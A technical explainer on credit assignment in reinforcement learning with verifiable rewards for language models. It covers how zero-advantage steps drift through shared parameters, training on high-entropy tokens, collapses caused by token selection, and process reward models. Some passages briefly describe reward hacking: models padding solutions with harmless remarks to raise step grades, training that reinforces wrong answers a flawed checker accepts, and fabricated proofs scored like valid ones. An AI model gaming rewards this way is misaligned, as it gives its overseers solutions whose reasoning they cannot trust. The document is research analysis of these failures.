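Training has no direct effect on a step with zero advantage, because the policy gradient multiplies each step's update by its advantage. The step can still change, because all steps share the same parameters and an update for one alters others. If the change makes answers wrong, the step's advantage is no longer zero, and outcome rewards can correct the change as long as the training method still credits the step, but nothing corrects it if the answers stay right. In several models, training on only the most uncertain fifth of tokens kept or raised accuracy, and ordinary RLVR leaves most token probabilities almost unchanged. But training on other selected groups of tokens has often led models to produce meaningless text. These experiments measured accuracy, response length and token probabilities, but rarely tested whether one step still followed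 from another.

### Why nothing need happen

With exact advantages, a step with zero advantage, such as step 3 of the sum-of-cubes example, adds nothing to the update. GRPO gives that step an average credit of 0.5, but its updates still cancel over many answers. The cancellation rests on an identity that Han and Hu (2026) use in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*:

Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

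The sum runs over everything the model might write at that point. The first equality holds because ∇ log π equals ∇π / π, and the second because the probabilities always add up to one. If all possible third steps earn the same average credit, that credit multiplies this sum, which is zero.

The argument requires all the options at a point to be equally good, which is not quite true of a calculation. In step 4, a wrong product ruins the answer. If p is the probability of the right product, and Q and Q′ are the chances of success after a right and a wrong one, the average push on the log-odds of the right product, log(p / (1 − p)), is:

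p(1 − p)(Q − Q′)

With Q − Q′ = 0.80, the push is 0.008 when the model is right 99% of the time and 0.072 when it is right 90% of the time. This push keeps the step correct, and a method that gives calculations no credit removes the push.

The cancellation can also fail because of clipping. GRPO multiplies each token's update by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer, and clipping limits this ratio. Suppose the model wrote "thus" and "so" equally often, and an earlier update has since changed their probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3. The ratios are 1.4 and 0.6, and the average gradient for the log-odds of "thus" is still zero:

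0.5 × 1.4 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0

If the algorithm limits the ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2, the same sum gives −0.10. An average credit of 0.5 then lowers the log-odds of "thus" by 0.05, although the choice of word has no effect on the answer. Han and Hu show that subtracting the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, generally leaves this bias in place when the ratios apply to single tokens. The bias disappears if the average of the clipped gradient is also subtracted.

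### How an update to one step changes another

Even where a step's own updates cancel, updates to other steps can move it. A model with only two steps shows how. Each step is a choice between a right and a wrong option, and the probability of the right one is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

The vector θ holds the parameters, which both steps share, and the unit vector x describes a step. Suppose the decisive step has a probability of 0.5 and an advantage of 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.5. One update adds 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.125 times the decisive step's vector to θ, which raises the step's probability from 0.5 to 0.531.

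The other step receives no credit and starts at 0.950. Its log-odds change by 0.125 times the dot product of the two vectors.

| Overlap | Log-odds of the uncredited step | Probability after the update |
|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 2.944 → 2.994 | 0.952 |
| 0 | 2.944 → 2.944 | 0.950 |
| −0.4 | 2.944 → 2.894 | 0.948 |

These shifts are tiny, but they accumulate. Each update changes the uncredited step's log-odds by 0.4 times as much as the decisive step's. By the time the decisive step's probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.95, the uncredited step's probability is 0.984 if the overlap is positive and 0.854 if it is negative. In the negative case, the uncredited step's error rate has almost tripled, although no update targeted it.

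In a real network, the overlap is the dot product of two gradients. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use a known formula for the drift of any response y to a question x under exact gradient updates:

d log π(y | x) / dt = average over questions x′ of Cov[ r(x′, y′), K ]

Here r is the reward for a response y′ to question x′, K is the overlap between the gradients of y and y′, and Cov is the covariance of r and K. The probability of y rises when responses that share its gradient direction tend to earn rewards. If every question had its own parameters, K would be zero between different questions, and only a question's own rewards would affect its responses. In the small networks that Li, Pandey and Chen trained, 13% of the overlaps they examined were negative. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) expands the same kind of expression token by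 token, so the change at one token includes a contribution from every token in every training answer.

Shared parameters can cause a whole training run to collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) examines training in which the model rewards itself without an answer key, which often helps at first and then collapses. Removing a direction in parameter space shared by the training problems prevented the collapse entirely, and adding that direction back caused the collapse. Sharing also protected the model, because improvements on one problem carried over to others, but this protection weakened during training.

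### Drift that makes answers wrong

Suppose now that the answer is right only if both steps are right, and the overlap is −0.4. If the training method credits both steps exactly, the average update to the second step's log-odds is proportional to:

(1 − p₂) − 0.4 × (1 − p₁)

The term (1 − p₂) comes from the second step's own credit, and the rest is interference from the decisive step. At the start, the sum is 0.05 − 0.20, so the second step gets worse. It improves only once its error rate exceeds 40% of the decisive step's error rate. The outcome depends on whether the second step matters to the answer and whether it receives credit.

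| Does the answer depend on the second step? | Steps that receive credit | Second step when the decisive step reaches 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | both | about 0.96, after a low of 0.93 |
| Yes | the decisive step only | 0.854 |
| No | both | 0.854 |

Training can therefore correct harmful drift, but only if the drift lowers the reward and the method assigns credit to the steps responsible. A method that estimates advantages can do this even if it credits few steps. A wrong second step after a right first one has an advantage of −0.95, so the method would discourage it whenever it occurred.

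A method that selects tokens by entropy might never select the second step. If the step has one right and one wrong option, its entropy is 0.20 at the start and 0.42 after the right option's probability has fallen to 0.854. Both values are below Wang and colleagues' cutoff of 0.672, which the step would reach only when the wrong option's probability is about 40%. If the errors were spread over many different wrong numbers, the step would reach the cutoff at a lower total error probability.

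### When correction comes too late or gets lost

*Reasoning Arena* (2026) points out that GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail, however much their reasoning differs. If drift lowers the chance of success, more groups fail entirely and provide no learning signal. With eight answers per question, all eight fail 6% of the time when the chance of success is 0.30, 66% when it is 0.05, and 92% when it is 0.01.

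*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which training with penalties for errors teaches a model to refuse every question. Once the model stops attempting answers, training has no right answers to reinforce, so the model never recovers.

Sampling noise is also a problem when errors are rare. If the model makes a particular mistake once in 100 attempts, 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no example of it. A technique that few training problems require may go many updates without any evidence of how reliable it is, while updates for other problems keep changing the parameters it uses.

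Damage can also be large in total but tiny at each token. If a solution has 1,000 routine tokens, any of which can spoil the answer, an error rate of 0.01% per token leaves about 90% of solutions intact. A rate of 0.1% leaves only 37%. The reward would drop sharply, but no token's probability would have changed by more than 0.1 percentage points. Uniform credit gives each of these tokens a small correction, whereas an entropy filter would ignore nearly all of them.

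### Drift that leaves the answer intact

When two ways of writing a solution are equally successful, the reward does not favour either one, but their probabilities still drift apart. For a model with separate parameters for each of N questions, Li, Pandey and Chen give the rate as:

d log(π₁ / π₂) / dt = (π₁ − π₂)(1 − V) / N

V is the chance of earning the reward. Suppose the model writes out 3 × 91 × 20 in 30% of its attempts and states 5,460 without derivation in 40%, and both versions always succeed. V is then 0.70, and training makes the unexplained version steadily more common relative to the explained one. Training amplifies whichever version was already more common, so the derivation would have gained if it had started ahead. The drift stops only when every attempt succeeds.

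When questions share parameters, whether training reinforces a habit also depends on how that habit is rewarded on other questions. Li, Pandey and Chen tested this with a small transformer that answered 64 multiplication questions, using a checker that always accepted the correct product and also accepted a chosen wrong answer. They varied the number of questions on which the checker accepted the same wrong answer, while keeping the number of checker errors per question constant. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of rewarded responses. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one question, training cut this share to 2.5%, because the checker penalised that answer on the other 63. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all questions, the share ended at 16.0% on average, and true accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 97.4% in the first case.

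At the high end, final shares ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs, with a median slightly below the starting level. A higher learning rate also amplified the shared error much more strongly. But wrong answers that were accepted on more questions survived better at every learning rate where training converged. This pattern disappeared when each question had its own parameters.

These responses were two-digit numbers with no reasoning steps, so the experiment supports only an analogy to reasoning chains. If a shortcut gives right answers on some problems and wrong answers on others, training should make it less common on all of them, including those where it works. This pressure would not apply to an omission that never causes a wrong answer, such as leaving out a product the model can reliably compute without writing it down.

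### Training on the most uncertain fifth of tokens

Wang and colleagues' experiment with high-entropy tokens is the best-known test of withholding credit from most of a chain. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets unlikely tokens gain probability more freely and omits the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table shows averages across six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Mean length, all tokens | Mean length, top 20% |
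|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 tokens | 5,508 tokens |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 tokens | 7,628 tokens |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 tokens | 7,227 tokens |

Larger models gained more accuracy. At 14 billion parameters, the score rose by 5.21 points on the 2024 AIME and 4.79 on the 2025 AIME. The 32-billion-parameter model also improved on programming problems, although it was trained mainly on mathematics. Responses became 24–61% longer, so the models produced more uncredited text, but their accuracy did not fall.

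Training on only the other 80% of tokens made the 8-billion-parameter model substantially worse. In the two larger models, crediting the top 10% of tokens gave slightly worse results than crediting the top 20%, and crediting all tokens gave clearly worse results. Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit to exploration, because the model's overall entropy stayed highest when they credited about 20%. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) reports substantial gains from crediting only the 10% of tokens that stood out most on a different measure of their probability distributions.

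High-probability tokens would have contributed little to the update anyway. The gradient for a chosen token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so reinforcing a token with a probability of 0.99 has a fiftieth of the effect of reinforcing one with a probability of 0.5. According to the review of earlier work in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), low-probability tokens dominate the GRPO gradient. Removing credit from high-probability tokens therefore loses less learning than the 80% figure suggests.

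Wang and colleagues recalculated the entropy threshold for each batch during training, so a routine token could start to receive credit if the model became uncertain about it. But in a 14-billion-parameter model, about 87% of the most uncertain positions before training were still among the most uncertain at the end, so the same kinds of token mostly went without credit throughout.

Later experiments by other researchers found no clear gain in smaller models. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on uncertain tokens averaged 43.3% accuracy, against 44.2% with a standard variant of GRPO. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found almost identical averages on Qwen3-8B, 34.35% and 34.39%. But accuracy fell from 5.83% to 1.84% on AIME problems, while it rose on MATH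 and Minerva, another set of mathematics and science questions.

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy, length and entropy. Their results show that routine steps remained good enough to support correct answers, but a model that had begun to omit derivations or write false statements that didn't affect the answer could have scored the same.

### How few tokens RLVR changes

Another way to look for drift is to compare a model's token probabilities before and after training. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparse but Critical*, using trained models' solutions to AIME problems. At each token, they gave the original model the same preceding text and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities match and about 0.69 when they don't overlap at all.

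In a 32-billion-parameter model, token probabilities at more than 83% of positions had almost zero divergence from the original model's after DAPO. After SimpleRL, a version of GRPO that restricts changes more tightly, the figure exceeded 98%. The nearly unchanged positions were mostly numbers, operators and the fixed parts of mathematical expressions. Changes were largest on average near the start of a response and rose slightly again towards the end. Where the probabilities changed, the trained model's most likely token had usually been among the original model's top three.

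Meng and colleagues then tested whether the changed positions explained the improvement. They let one model write a solution, but took the next token from the other model wherever the two disagreed strongly. The table gives results on the 2024 AIME, counting only replacements that changed the token.

| Training method | Replacement | Tokens replaced per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | trained model's tokens in the original's text | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% |
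| SimpleRL | original model's tokens in the trained one's text | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% → below 8.3% |
| DAPO | trained model's tokens in the original's text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% |
| DAPO | original model's tokens in the trained one's text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → below 8.5% |

On the 2025 AIME, replacing 13 of the original model's tokens with tokens from the SimpleRL model raised its accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, higher than the SimpleRL model's own accuracy. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of replacements grew, so the improvement did not depend on a single token. Many of the harmful replacements looked reasonable to a human reader.

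The original model wrote more than 90% of the text in these solutions, which were as accurate as the trained model's own. It could therefore already carry out routine steps well enough once the trained model had supplied the important choices. This supports the view that most steps do not need to change for accuracy to improve.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given solutions token by token, changed far more positions, and the changes extended across the whole response. Imitation pushes every token towards a target, whereas the updates in RLVR largely cancel out where the choice of token doesn't affect the reward. The sparsity that Meng and colleagues found therefore doesn't occur in all forms of fine-tuning.

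But a step can become less reliable even when its divergence is low. If a calculation's error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the divergence is less than 0.001. The fall from 0.950 to 0.854 in the two-step model has a divergence of only 0.014, far below Meng and colleagues' threshold of 0.1 for a large change. Their main analysis also left out the least likely tokens at each position, where rare errors would appear, although they report that the overall sparsity held with fuller estimates.

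The training methods in this study also credited every token, so the results show that uniform credit leaves most tokens nearly unchanged, but not what happens when a method withholds credit from them. In a separate training experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, Meng and colleagues gave extra weight either to the tokens that were changing most or to those that were changing least. Average accuracy rose from 42.5% to 45.1% with the first method and to 44.9% with the second, so favoring the tokens that were changing most had no clear advantage over favoring those that were changing least.

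### When selected tokens make training collapse

Other ways of choosing a fifth of the tokens have worked poorly. Li, Wu and colleagues ranked tokens by attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier text when it writes a token. Attention entropy was only weakly correlated with token entropy. They trained Qwen3-8B on one group of tokens at a time.

| Tokens that received credit | Result |
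|---|---|
| Random 20% | 97.8% of the accuracy reached with all tokens |
| Lowest attention entropy, 20% | stable, but weaker on hard problems |
| Highest attention entropy, 20% | collapse in 5 of 8 runs |
| Lowest token entropy, 20% | accuracy near zero on most tests, responses shrinking to almost nothing |
| First 20% of the response | almost no learning, with shrinking responses |
| Last 20% of the response | some learning, but far less than with all tokens |

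The collapses under high attention entropy took different forms. Some models wrote very short answers early in training. In others, answer length suddenly jumped and rewards then fell, or accuracy improved for a while before the reasoning gradually deteriorated. The three surviving runs averaged 12.31% on AIME problems, compared with 5.83% for training on all tokens, so the selected tokens did carry useful information. Li, Wu and colleagues checked whether larger updates caused the failures, since averaging over only the selected tokens makes each one count about five times as much. When they averaged over the full response instead, the models learned little and wrote short answers, and training did not stabilize.

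The method did better when it adjusted credit without removing it entirely from any token. Li, Wu and colleagues gave every token some weight, favouring tokens with low attention entropy early in training and those with high attention entropy later. Average accuracy rose from 34.39% to as much as 37.40%. S-trace also gives every token some credit.

YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, explain some of these failures by looking at tokens that the model did not choose. When an update changes the probability of a sampled token s, the probability of another token i changes by approximately:

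Δpᵢ = ηA pᵢ (C − pₛ − pᵢ)

Here η is the step size, A is the advantage, and C is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so C is 0.42. The model chooses one of the tokens at 0.1, and the answer is right. With ηA = 0.5, that token's probability rises by 0.061. The unused tokens at 0.2 and 0.1 also rise, by 0.012 and 0.011, while the most likely token falls by 0.084. Rewarding one unlikely choice therefore makes the other unlikely choices more likely, although they did not contribute to the answer.

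YSS and colleagues call a chosen token a peak if its probability is at least C and a valley otherwise. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each combination of token type and advantage.

| Tokens that received credit | Result |
|---|---|
| Peaks in successful answers | stable, but progress soon stopped |
| Valleys in successful answers | collapse into increasingly random text |
| Peaks in failed answers | collapse into increasingly random text |
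| Valleys in failed answers | early improvement, then repetitive or generic text |

Training on valleys from successful and failed answers together was more stable, because the two have opposite effects on entropy. Valleys occur mostly where the model is uncertain, so this mixture resembles the selection Wang and colleagues used, which may explain why their models did not collapse. The amount of uncredited text does not determine the result by itself, since training on all tokens from successful answers and none from failed ones performed about as well as DAPO.

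### Random selection and biased selection

The success of the random 20% has a simple explanation. Let u be a token's contribution to the update and w the weight that the method gives it. The average weighted contribution is:

E[wu] = E[w] E[u] + Cov(w, u)

If the weights are random, the covariance is zero and the expected update keeps its direction. Every kind of step also receives credit in some answers. If the weights depend on the token's probability or entropy, the covariance is generally not zero, and the method optimizes a different objective. Selection by exact advantage avoids this problem when it drops only tokens with zero advantage, since their updates would have been zero.

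In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how changing the credit given to tokens affects a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. They multiplied the credit of tokens with a probability below 0.1 by 1.2, 2 or 3. Training normally uses one program to write answers and another to update the model, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. With the extra weight, this mismatch grew and the model's accuracy declined irreversibly. Even a 20% increase in weight made the mismatch grow. Reducing the weight of unlikely tokens had a similar effect, but applying random weights with an average of one did not.

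Dong and colleagues describe a feedback loop. The mismatch is largest for unlikely tokens, so it distorts their weights, and training on the distorted weights increases the mismatch. Returning to an earlier version of the model or changing the training data did not prevent the collapse. A conventional 7-billion-parameter model also got worse with biased weights, but under ordinary training its mismatch grew far less than the mixture-of-experts model's. Biased selection can therefore cause failure but does not always do so. Wang and colleagues' selection by entropy is also biased, yet it improved their larger models.

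### How small disturbances spread through a chain

A disturbance can spread because each new token depends on the text the model has already written. If the model writes an odd word, it must then continue a text unlike those it has learned to continue, which may make another odd word more likely. Wang and colleagues made a model choose its tokens more randomly. This did much less harm at tokens where the model was uncertain than at routine tokens, where it was confident and the added randomness could produce nonsense.

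Jiang and colleagues produced a more severe cascade during training. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model a bonus for entropy, a common way to encourage exploration. Training remained stable with a bonus coefficient of 0.001, but with 0.005, entropy exploded at the 40th training step. Before training, a few sensible words held most of the probability for the first token of a sample answer. Afterwards, the probability was spread almost evenly across the vocabulary, and the answer was mostly meaningless, with high entropy at almost every position. They suggest that early uncertainty set off a chain reaction, which has more chances to occur in a longer answer.

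The entropy bonus, not sparse credit, caused this collapse, and the detailed comparison covers only one question. But any update that makes routine tokens less predictable could lead to the same spread. Jiang and colleagues limited the bonus to plausible words at the most uncertain positions and kept average entropy near its starting level. This gave an average accuracy of 46.1% on five benchmarks, compared with 44.5% for the ordinary bonus.

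Average entropy, however, is an unreliable warning sign. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) finds that it does not consistently track reasoning performance, and points out that the average mixes successful answers with failed ones, reasoning with formatting, and both with the effects of length. Entropy can also fall while the text gets worse, as in the repetitive answers that YSS and colleagues observed.

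Text that has collapsed in these ways is incoherent and fails to earn rewards, so the problem shows up in accuracy. But a model that states 5,460 without deriving it may show no change in reward, length or average entropy. To find that kind of drift, someone has to judge the written steps.

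## Process supervision and what grading every step adds

Process supervision grades the intermediate steps of a solution as well as, or instead of, its final answer. The grades usually come from a process reward model (PRM), a second model trained to recognise faulty steps. These grades can catch bad reasoning behind a right answer, but only if the PRM was trained on labels based on whether each step is itself correct. Many automatic labels are based on how often a step leads to the right answer, so they miss the same errors as outcome rewards. Models can also exploit step grades, for instance by padding a solution with safe remarks.

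### How a process reward model works

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision (2024)* distinguishes two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that the final answer is right, given a question and a complete solution. A process reward model (PRM) estimates the probability that each step is correct.

To build a PRM, researchers collect solutions from a language model, split them into steps, usually at line breaks, and give each step a label yₜ, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. They then train another language model to predict each label from the question and the text up to that point. Training minimises the loss:

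loss = −Σₜ [ yₜ log qₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − qₜ) ]

Here qₜ is the PRM's probability that step t is correct. Confident mistakes add the most to the loss. If a step is wrong, a prediction of 0.9 adds 2.3 and a prediction of 0.6 adds 0.9. Once trained, the PRM can grade every step of a new solution in one pass.

Researchers use the grades in two ways. They can have a model write many solutions to a question and keep the one with the best grades, which leaves the model unchanged. Or they can use the grades as rewards to train the model to write steps that the PRM grades highly. Training is riskier because it gives the model many chances to produce steps that the PRM mistakenly grades highly, and then rewards it for repeating whatever raised the grade.

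### Right answers with wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They counted wrong final answers and had human graders check 200 solutions with correct answers from each version of the model. The trace error is the share of those solutions with at least one wrong step.

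In the table, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem. A majority vote or a reward model then chose among them.

| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer rewards only | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then final-answer rewards | majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
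| Final-answer rewards only | outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then PRM grades | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model's grades | outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The best earlier model with a known trace error had a trace error rate of 14.0%. In one flawed solution, the model correctly calculated that a man uses six face masks a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and doubled the number to reach the right answer of 12.

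The model in the first row, trained with final-answer rewards, has nearly twice the trace error of the model in the second row at almost the same accuracy. But it also saw only five worked examples, while the second model learned from thousands of human solutions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. The third row is a cleaner test, because it adds final-answer rewards to the model trained on human solutions. Trace error rose only from 11.4% to 12.1%, which was not statistically significant. The graders also disagreed often. The 19.8% is the average of 7.9%, which counts only errors that both graders saw, and 31.7%, which counts errors that either saw.

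A reward model trained only on final answers still cut the imitation-trained model's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Its step-by-step predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for such a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

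For the PRM's training data, graders marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. A major mistake was a step that contained an incorrect statement, or one that had to be undone before the solution could succeed. Every step from that point on counted as incorrect. Stating 5,460 without deriving it would not count as a major mistake. The trace error therefore measures validity and would miss many gaps in coherence.

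### PRM800K

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. Labelers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and free of hard-to-verify computations, positive if it also made progress, and negative otherwise.

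In the main phase, graders stopped at the first negative step, which kept the cost down and simplified the comparison. Step labels and a final verdict then both show that every step of a correct solution is right, but for an incorrect solution, step labels also show where the first mistake is.

Lightman and colleagues mostly chose to label solutions that the current PRM had rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, since each was certain to contain a mistake the PRM had missed. They estimate that this made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. It also meant that only 14% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer, so the dataset gives a PRM relatively little training on faulty steps in such solutions.

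Each solution's score was the product of the probabilities that the process reward model (PRM) assigned to its steps being correct. For each of 500 test problems, the PRM chose the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 solutions, and its choice was right 78.2% of the time. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

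The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled test with smaller models. They used the large PRM in place of human graders and labelled the same solutions in three ways. Labelling each step produced the best reward model, followed by the large PRM's overall verdict and then by checking the final answer. The gap between the last two probably arises because an answer check accepts solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

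Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final-answer accuracy between process and outcome supervision. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the earlier study's smaller number of step labels, because the advantage of step labels grew with scale in their own data. But they judged the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so their results do not show that the PRM chose solutions with sounder reasoning. They also did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions.

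Labelling steps only up to the first error works well for solutions that go straight from question to answer, but less well for newer reasoning models, which often make a mistake, notice it and correct it. If the mistake gets a grade of 0.05, the product of the step grades cannot exceed 0.05, even if the corrected solution is sound.

### Labels without human graders

Human labels are expensive, and most later PRMs learn from automatic ones. Math-Shepherd, an influential 2023 method described in *Athena* (2025), restarts a model after each step, as VinePPO does, and uses the continuations' success rate as the step's label. A variant uses a binary label, marking a step correct if at least one continuation succeeds. Math-Shepherd then trains a PRM to predict these labels, so grading a new solution takes no restarts.

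These labels estimate a step's value, meaning the model's chance of reaching the correct answer from there, which can differ from whether the step is correct. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of succeeding after a correct but difficult step, and the same chance of noticing a wrong step and recovering. With eight continuations, at least one succeeds 57% of the time in both cases (1 − 0.9⁸). Sampling more continuations would not distinguish the two steps, since their values are identical.

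The choice of label therefore determines which faults a PRM can learn to find. The labels for variants of the sum-of-cubes solution would be roughly as follows.

| Step | Uesato's rule | PRM800K's rule | Restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 91 × 20 = 5,640", if the model then silently uses 5,460 | incorrect | negative | about as good as the right product |
| 5,460 stated without the multiplication | correct | positive | as good as with the multiplication |
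| "20 is also divisible by 4" | correct | neutral | no change |
| A sound step from which the model rarely finishes | correct | positive | poor |

PRM800K's rule comes closest to testing coherence. It accepts the unexplained 5,460 because a reader can easily check the product, but it would reject an unexplained step the reader could not check.

Later methods mostly try to reduce the computation spent on restarts or the noise in the labels they produce. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* introduces OmegaPRM, which combines tree search with a binary search for the first error. The binary search restarts from the middle of a wrong solution. If some continuation succeeds, it searches the second half, and otherwise the first. In a 64-step solution, this takes about six rounds of restarts instead of 64. *MM-PRM* (2025), which applies step grading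 to problems with images, describes tree search as the most effective recent way to produce step labels at scale.

Athena has both a weak and a strong model complete the solution from each step, and keeps only the step labels on which they agree. A strong model may recover from a bad step and a weak one may fail after a good step, so requiring agreement removes some errors of both kinds. It does not remove errors the models share, such as when both ignore a false statement and the step is labeled correct.

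Another option is to have a language model grade the steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) does this for models that search documents before answering. Human graders agreed with its labels on 84% of steps in a sample of 50 solutions. When a stronger model audited the labels, Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps. The paper attributes the last figure to how subjective it is to judge whether a passage of reasoning adds anything useful. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, so the figure is imprecise, but they are the steps for which reliable grades matter most here.

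Proofs can be checked more objectively. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language, using step labels based on Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. It also labels each failing step with a type of mathematical error. The Lean-based labels do not depend on whether the rest of the proof reaches the right conclusion, so they can catch an error that a later error cancels. This still requires translating each ordinary-language step into Lean correctly.

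### Why shaping refunds its penalties

Step rewards can speed up learning, but they can also change what a model learns to do. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid the second effect. Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ, called the potential, to every state, and adds a reward for each change in it:

F(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

With γ = 1, the additions cancel in sequence, and only the first and last potentials remain. If the potential after the final answer is zero, the total reward for a solution is:

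R − Φ(question)

Every solution to the same question loses the same amount, so the ranking of solutions and the best policy don't change. This holds for any Φ, even a poor one.

The same cancellation prevents shaping from favouring sound reasoning. Suppose Φ is a PRM's estimated probability that every step so far is correct. One solution to the sum-of-cubes problem is sound throughout, while another wrongly has 5,640 in step 4, followed by a subtraction error that offsets the first mistake and gives 2,540.

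| Step | Φ afterwards, sound | Reward, sound | Φ afterwards, flawed | Reward, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.90 |
| 5 | 0 (end) | 0 | 0 (end) | +0.90 |
| Total | | 0 | | 0 |

The wrong product incurs an immediate penalty of 0.90, but the right answer fully cancels it one step later. A solution with a wrong answer would end with a total of −1. Shaping provides the PRM's score early without letting it affect the final comparison.

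The temporary penalty would have no effect on a learner with exact value estimates. Shaping reduces the value of each state by Φ, so the advantage of a step becomes F + [V(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ₊₁)] − [V(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ)]. The shaping terms cancel, which leaves the original advantage. If the estimates are poor, the penalty may discourage the wrong product for a while, but nothing in the objective makes that effect last.

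A reward that favours sound solutions has to change the objective. One could add βG to the outcome reward, where G is a grade for the reasoning as a whole and β is its weight. With β = 0.2, the best policy would give up ten percentage points of accuracy if that raised the average grade by more than 0.5. The designer must then decide how much accuracy to trade for sound steps, and any errors in the PRM's grades become part of the objective.

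### Is outcome supervision harder?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under standard assumptions, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to factors polynomial in the length of the chain. Under these assumptions, a learner that sees only outcomes does not need exponentially more examples, even though the number of possible chains grows exponentially with length. The main assumption is coverage, meaning that the training data must include the kinds of state a good policy would visit. They also prove that a policy's advantages can serve as optimal step rewards, and that a learner with a checker and the ability to restart can obtain them without human step labels.

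A polynomial factor can still be large. For a chain of 100 steps, for example, the square of the length is 10,000. The theorem is also about the number of examples needed, not the amount of computation, so it doesn't guarantee that an ordinary training run will find the solution. Jia and colleagues suggest that when step labels do better in practice, the cause is more likely a limitation of current algorithms than a lack of information in the outcomes.

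For drift, their result has the same limit as shaping, because it compares policies by expected reward. A policy that derives 5,460 and a policy that only states it have equal expected reward if both always reach 2,540, so a learner that returns either one meets the guarantee. Both theorems assume an objective in which the steps themselves don't matter, so neither counts against grading steps when they do.

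*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in terms of compression. Any reward turns many features of a solution into one number, so solutions of very different quality, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can receive the same score. Training may favour the fabricated proof if it is easier to produce.

### Padding, sums and minimums

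Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards. If a PRM grades each step between 0 and 1 and training adds the grades, every acceptable step increases the total, even if the solution doesn't need it. The table compares four ways of combining invented grades for the sum-of-cubes solution. The five sound steps receive 0.90, 0.80, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90. A true but unnecessary remark receives 0.99, and a wrong product in step 4 receives 0.10.

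| Solution | Sum | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sound steps | 4.50 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| The same, plus four idle remarks | 8.46 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
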